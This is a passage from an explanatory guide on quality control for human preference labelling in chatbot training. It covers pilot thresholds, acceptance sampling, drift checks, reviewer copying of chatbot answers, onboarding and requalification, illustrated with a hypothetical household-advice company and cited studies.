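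The specialists also need enough time. The correct answers in the reading task came from three to five people working without a time limit, while the reviewers had three minutes. A nurse with the same six minutes as a reviewer may make the same mistakes when checking a dose means looking up two leaflets. Cost is the main obstacle, and most of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that money or time kept them from using experts regularly.

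A test shows how well people work when they know it counts. Those interviewees mostly blamed errors on tiredness or shortcuts, such as judging a text's mood from a few keywords, rather than on cheating. A short test taken on a good day may not reveal either problem. Hiding gold items, which have known answers, in the ordinary work gives a better picture, provided reviewers can't tell them from the rest. Otherwise, the company learns only how reviewers perform on gold items.

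Use of AI tools is harder to detect because it can raise agreement without lowering accuracy. Suppose all 22 reviewers are right 85% of the time and err independently, so that any two agree on 74.5% of comparisons. Six of them then start copying one chatbot's answers, which are also right 85% of the time. These six now always agree with one another, so average agreement rises to 76%, while accuracy on gold items stays the same. But if two of the three labels on a comparison come from copiers, the majority vote is always the chatbot's answer.

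Some reviewers use AI against the rules, but current evidence doesn't show how many. Two of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed in late 2025 described trouble preventing unwanted AI use by crowdworkers. The retail specialist in the Verge report had also used chatbots against the rules. Even permitted AI help can change labels. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which people who worked alongside a language model adopted labels from it that they would not have chosen on their own.

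A strong chatbot may label accuracy better than a tired reviewer on many questions. But if reviewers submit a chatbot's verdicts as their own, the company pays for human judgement and trains its chatbot on another chatbot's verdicts, including any mistakes the two share. It could buy AI labels openly for much less and keep people for an independent check. Reviewers can't defend using a chatbot for tone labels on the same grounds, because the company asked what users prefer.

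Identical wording in the written reasons, or perfect agreement between two strangers, may expose some copying. The company could also plant an error that popular chatbots are known to miss. That check stops working when the chatbots improve, and a reviewer who rewrites the copied reasons and changes a few labels will probably go unnoticed.

### A check for each fault

Most of the useful checks change one feature of an item and keep the rest the same. To test whether reviewers rely on length, the company can show them pairs of equally long answers. Reviewers who rely on length alone would fall to about 50% accuracy, while competent ones would stay near their usual level. The company can also add true but pointless sentences to a copy of an answer. Reviewers following the household rubric should rate the copy and the original equally.

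To test whether confident wording makes reviewers miss errors, a specialist can plant one wrong fact in an answer and write a confident and a cautious version. Each reviewer should see only one version, because a reviewer who saw both would remember the error. If reviewers find the error in 80 of 100 cautious versions and 60 of 100 confident ones, the 20-point gap is well outside the margin of error of about 12 points.

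| Fault | What agreement looks like | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer guesses | Low for that reviewer | Repeated items; gold items |
| Reviewers have no settled preference | Usually low | Repeated items |
| Everyone favours the answer on one side | High, if all see the same order | Swapped order |
| Everyone favours longer answers | High | Length-matched pairs, and pairs where the shorter answer is better |
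| Everyone trusts confident wording | High | Planted errors in confident and cautious versions |
| Reviewers steadily read a criterion differently | Low on some types of item | Interviews and written reasons; repeated items miss it |
| The whole group is too lenient | High | Answers scored by outside experts |
| Everyone lacks the same knowledge | High | Experts with more time |
| Reviewers try hard only on tests | Normal on the test | Planted errors in ordinary work |
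| Reviewers copy a chatbot and disguise it | Normal or high | Nothing reliable known |
| Reviewers and experts share a false belief | High | Nothing known within the project |

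## Deciding to start production and checking the first batches

The household company now has version 1.1 of its guidance and 22 qualified reviewers, but it still has to decide whether to give them the 20,000 comparisons. It should write down its conditions for starting, and who judges each one, before it sees the results, because a team with reviewers waiting for work will be inclined to conclude that it is ready.

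### Conditions for starting

| Condition | Household standard | Who decides | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance is fixed | No pending edit would change a label | Editor of the guidance | Finish the edit and retest the clause |
| Pilot agreement | The lower end of the 95% interval is at least 80% | Project manager | Read the disputes and revise |
| Critical errors | At most one in 150 safety comparisons | Specialists | Retrain reviewers on safety and test again |
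| Open rulings | None on safety; every other question has an owner | The adjudicator on the product team | Hold back the items concerned |
| Escalation | Specialists can answer within three working days | Project manager | Hold back the topic or slow down |
| Reviewers | At least 18 are qualified and available | Project manager | Test more candidates |

Suppose reviewers split two to one on 44 of the 200 random comparisons used to test version 1.1. Agreement between pairs of reviewers is then 85%. The three labels on each comparison are not independent, so the margin of error is based on the 200 comparisons, not the 600 pairs of labels. The share of split comparisons is 22%, give or take 5.7 points. In each split, two of the three pairs disagree, so the margin on agreement is two-thirds as large, or 3.8 points. The lower end is about 81%, which meets the standard. With the same result on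 only 50 comparisons, the lower end would be about 78%, which would not.

A critical error here is a final label that prefers an unsafe answer to a safe one. The company has to count these errors separately because a random sample includes few comparisons where one could occur. If 20 of the 200 comparisons set a safe answer against an unsafe one, and reviewers got all 20 right, their true error rate could still be as high as 14%. The specialists therefore collect 150 such comparisons, and two reviewers label each. Disagreements about safety go to a specialist, so an error reaches the final label only if both reviewers make it. If each reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, independently, the team has about a 95% chance of meeting the standard, but that chance drops below 1% if all the reviewers get the same 5% of comparisons wrong.

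### Starting in full, in stages or later

At six minutes per label, 22 people working 20 hours a week produce 4,400 labels a week, enough for 2,200 comparisons. If a fault in the guidance spoils every label, and the company needs two weeks of full production to notice and correct it, the company would lose 8,800 labels. At $2.50 per label, that would cost $22,000.

| Choice | Production labels lost | Cost of redoing them | Cost even if the guidance is right |
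|---|---|---|---|
| Start in full | 8,800 | $22,000 | None |
| Label 500 comparisons, then pause | 1,000 | $2,500 | Most of a week |
| Delay for another test on 200 comparisons | None, if the test finds the fault | None, if the test finds the fault | $1,500 and about two weeks |

Delaying production for another test is the safest choice only if that test finds the problem. A fault that affects one comparison in 200 has a 63% chance of appearing in another test of 200 comparisons and a 92% chance of appearing in a first production stage of 500.

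If the company has promised everyone 20 hours a week, the pause in a staged start costs about $8,500 in idle pay, and staging saves money only if a fault this serious is at least 44% likely. The company can avoid the idle pay by agreeing in advance that the first week will have about five hours of work. Staging saves less when the fault affects fewer labels. If it affects only a tenth of them and a search can find those labels, repairs after a full start cost $2,200.

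*Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) describes a staged start at the data company Centific, where reviewers marked personal information in text. For Polish, the volume grew from about 80 tasks in the pilot to 1,000–1,200 in training and 4,000–4,200 in production. Experts reviewed every flagged case in the pilot, 50–80% of disagreements in training, and 10–15% of the data in production. Meena and colleagues report that quality improved over the phases, but they had no comparison group that started at full volume.

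*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a stricter requirement for starting production of preference data. Its reviewers gave their own opinions, so the researchers tested attention and effort instead of agreement. Groups of 500 people each completed ten training tasks per person. A group could enter production only after it had passed 85% of its attention tests and auditors had rated 85% of the written reasons they sampled as medium or high quality. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks, or about 470 per group. That was enough to judge a group, but it was only about one test per person, so individual checks had to continue in production, where people explained 28% of their choices. The project removed more than 350 people in all.

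Repeated pilots can also delay production. *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of translation errors in Chinese languages, added rounds of ten examples to its Cantonese pilot until agreement was sufficient. Such short rounds are useful for discussion but are a weak test of whether reviewers are ready. If reviewers truly agree on 70% of items and must agree on at least eight of the ten to pass, they have a 38% chance of passing one round and an 85% chance of passing at least one of four.

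### A start with one condition unmet

The household company meets five of its conditions but not the one on escalation. It expects 5% of comparisons, or 110 a week, to need a specialist. If 30% of those concern health, a nurse has to settle 33 a week, which takes a little over eight hours at 15 minutes each. The company has one nurse for four hours a week, which is enough time for 16. The backlog would grow by about 17 a week and reach about 150 after nine weeks.

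The project manager therefore holds back the health questions, about 6,000 comparisons, and approves the other 14,000. These will take the reviewers just over six weeks. If the company finds a second nurse in that time, the project can still finish on schedule. Starting the health questions now and telling reviewers to manage without the nurse would in effect forbid them to skip the questions where guesses do the most harm.

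The approved part starts with 500 comparisons, none of which goes into training until specialists have inspected the batch.

### Inspecting the first batch

The company can decide whether to accept a batch without estimating its error rate precisely. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends acceptance sampling, which manufacturers use to check deliveries. An inspector checks a random sample and rejects the batch if the number of errors exceeds a set limit. The limit and the sample size depend on the tolerated risks of rejecting a good batch and accepting a bad one. Klie and colleagues calculate that this can take up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate, especially if the inspector stops as soon as the result is clear.

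Two reviewers who are each right 85% of the time, with a third to settle disagreements, should get about 6% of labels wrong. The company decides that a 12% error rate would be unacceptable. Specialists inspect 150 of the 500 comparisons and accept the batch if they find no more than 13 errors. This plan rejects a batch with 6% errors about 4% of the time and accepts one with 12% errors about 9% of the time. At 15 minutes per comparison, the inspection takes 37.5 hours.

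Inspecting a fixed percentage of each batch gives much less predictable protection. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark based on people's judgements of video, inspected 20% of each batch and had a different person relabel the whole batch if more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, a batch of 500 would pass this check less than 1% of the time, but a batch of 50 would pass 35% of the time because the inspector sees only ten labels. Relabelling by someone else is the wrong remedy if the instructions caused the errors, so the company should read the errors before deciding who redoes the work.

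*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of publications with human labels reported an error rate. The median sample was 200 items and the median error rate was 6%, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

The calculations assume that errors are independent, but in preference data they tend to cluster by topic and by reviewer, so the company should sample every topic and reviewer. It should also look further whenever it finds a critical error, even in a batch that passes.

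### Checks for drift

Reviewers can meet every condition in the first week and apply the guidance differently by the sixth week. An average over the whole project can hide this drift. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first production batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with more than half of the fall between the fourth and fifth batches. Agreement across all batches was still 0.76, a value commonly called "excellent".

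Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having everyone finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. But the early batches also had the shortest gaps, so fatigue in the later ones could explain part of the difference. Students labelling the same tweet at the same time may also have talked about it. It is easier to accept their advice to report agreement for each batch and to watch for long runs of the same label, which grew more common in the later batches. Speed was not a useful warning sign, because students spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

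Attention checks can miss gradual changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from crowdworkers who each labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in. One person who passed the checks improved at first, was almost perfect for most of the session, then declined in the second half and partly recovered.

Every item in the household project has two labels, so the company can measure agreement without the shared pool of items that Stiennon and colleagues used. But agreement will not fall if all 22 reviewers drift in the same direction. To detect that, the company needs the other check from the 2020 study, which is to repeat the same type of comparison in every batch. Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from one unchanging model with human-written ones, and found that the preference rate stayed roughly constant, "within noise".

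That result is only as reassuring as the sample is large. To compare a preference rate in two periods, the number of comparisons needed in each is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂. For a fall from 70% to 62%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4456 / 0.0064, or about 550.

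| Fall in the preference rate | Comparisons needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 70% to 55% | 160 |
| 70% to 60% | 350 |
| 70% to 62% | 550 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,370 |

The household company could keep two old versions of its chatbot unchanged and have them answer new questions in the same mix. Labeling 550 comparisons once each costs about $1,400. Those 550 labels are 12.5% of a week's labels but only 4% of three weeks' labels, so the company would run the check every three weeks. If the rate changes, the company still has to find out why, because a new ruling or a change in reviewers could have the same effect as drift.

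Repeating identical items takes fewer comparisons, because each reviewer's labels are compared with their own earlier ones. If a fifth of labels would change anyway, about 240 repeats are enough to detect the same fall of eight points. But reviewers may remember the items, and the company first has to measure how often labels change without any drift. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating even after a short interval.

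Small sets of repeats can miss a real shift. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two people judge whether uses of antithesis in research papers were annoying, with 80 hidden repeats each. For papers from 2026, one person's share of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. Among that person's repeats, only two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed back, which is far too few to confirm a shift. A real rise of 4.4 points would change only three or four labels in 80 on average.

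Regular contact with reviewers helps the company interpret these numbers. For *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), the researchers met reviewers twice in the first week and weekly after that, but calculated agreement only at the halfway point, which in the household project would be after 10,000 comparisons. *MENLO* (2025), a dataset of responses in 47 languages, used two or three question sessions a week for its expert reviewers and one a week for its vendors' reviewers. It also kept a log of difficult cases and compared the vendors' labels with expert gold labels during the work.

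### When a new reviewer joins

Replacing one reviewer can change a team's agreement as much as months of drift. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026), three people judged whether news and Reddit texts stigmatised mental illness. In the second round, all three agreed on 62% of texts. In the third, a doctoral student replaced a professor, and agreement fell to 39%.

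| | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 62% | 39% |
| The two who stayed agree with each other | 68% | 69% |
| The third person agrees with one of them | 70% | 54% |
| The third person agrees with the other | 85% | 55% |

The third round also used a new decision rule and different texts, but the two people who stayed agreed as often as before, so the change of person is the more likely cause. The newcomer marked 67% of texts as stigmatising, compared with 30% and 25% for the other two. Two people who mark 67% and 30% must disagree on at least 37% of texts, however carefully they both read. The actual disagreement was about 45%, so most of it came from a different threshold.

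These figures do not show whose threshold was right. The newcomer may have seen stigma that the others had learned to overlook. The team discussed the disputed texts to settle them and clarified its guidelines. Before the fourth round, everyone also did a training exercise on borderline cases involving a different distinction.

In the household project, a new reviewer who has passed the test labels 100 comparisons that two experienced reviewers also label. The company keeps the new reviewer's labels out of training until it has compared how often each person chooses each option. About 30 shared items would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as 67% versus 30%. If the new reviewer's choices differ, a specialist judges the disputed items before anyone decides who needs retraining. The company also reports agreement with and without new reviewers, so that if they lower the overall figure,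 it does not rewrite guidance that still works.

### When reviewers must requalify

A pass on the original test covers only the rules, questions and answers of that time.

| Change | Who takes a new test | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| A rule changes | Everyone who applies it | New items on both sides of the changed boundary |
| A new kind of prompt arrives | Everyone who will label it | Explained examples, then unseen items of that kind |
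| The chatbot becomes much stronger | Everyone | Gold items made from its recent answers |
| A new vendor joins | All its reviewers | The full test, plus comparisons that both vendors label |

When the health questions start, they count as a new kind of prompt, because reviewers will have gone weeks without applying the rules about doses.

A stronger chatbot is the easiest change to overlook because the guidance stays the same. Reviewing gets harder as the chatbot's obvious mistakes disappear, but a reviewer can keep passing a test built from last year's answers. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement with researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient reviewers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same trained model, and the household project's comparisons become more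 like these as its chatbot improves. To find out why agreement has fallen, the company can check results on new answers against results on its unchanged comparisons. If agreement falls only on the new answers, the task has probably become harder, and reviewers may need more time or specialist help. If it falls on both, the reviewers have probably changed.

A reviewer who fails the new test stops labelling that kind of item but can continue with the rest. A specialist then checks a sample of the labels that person has made since the change, and the company relabels them if the same mistakes appear.
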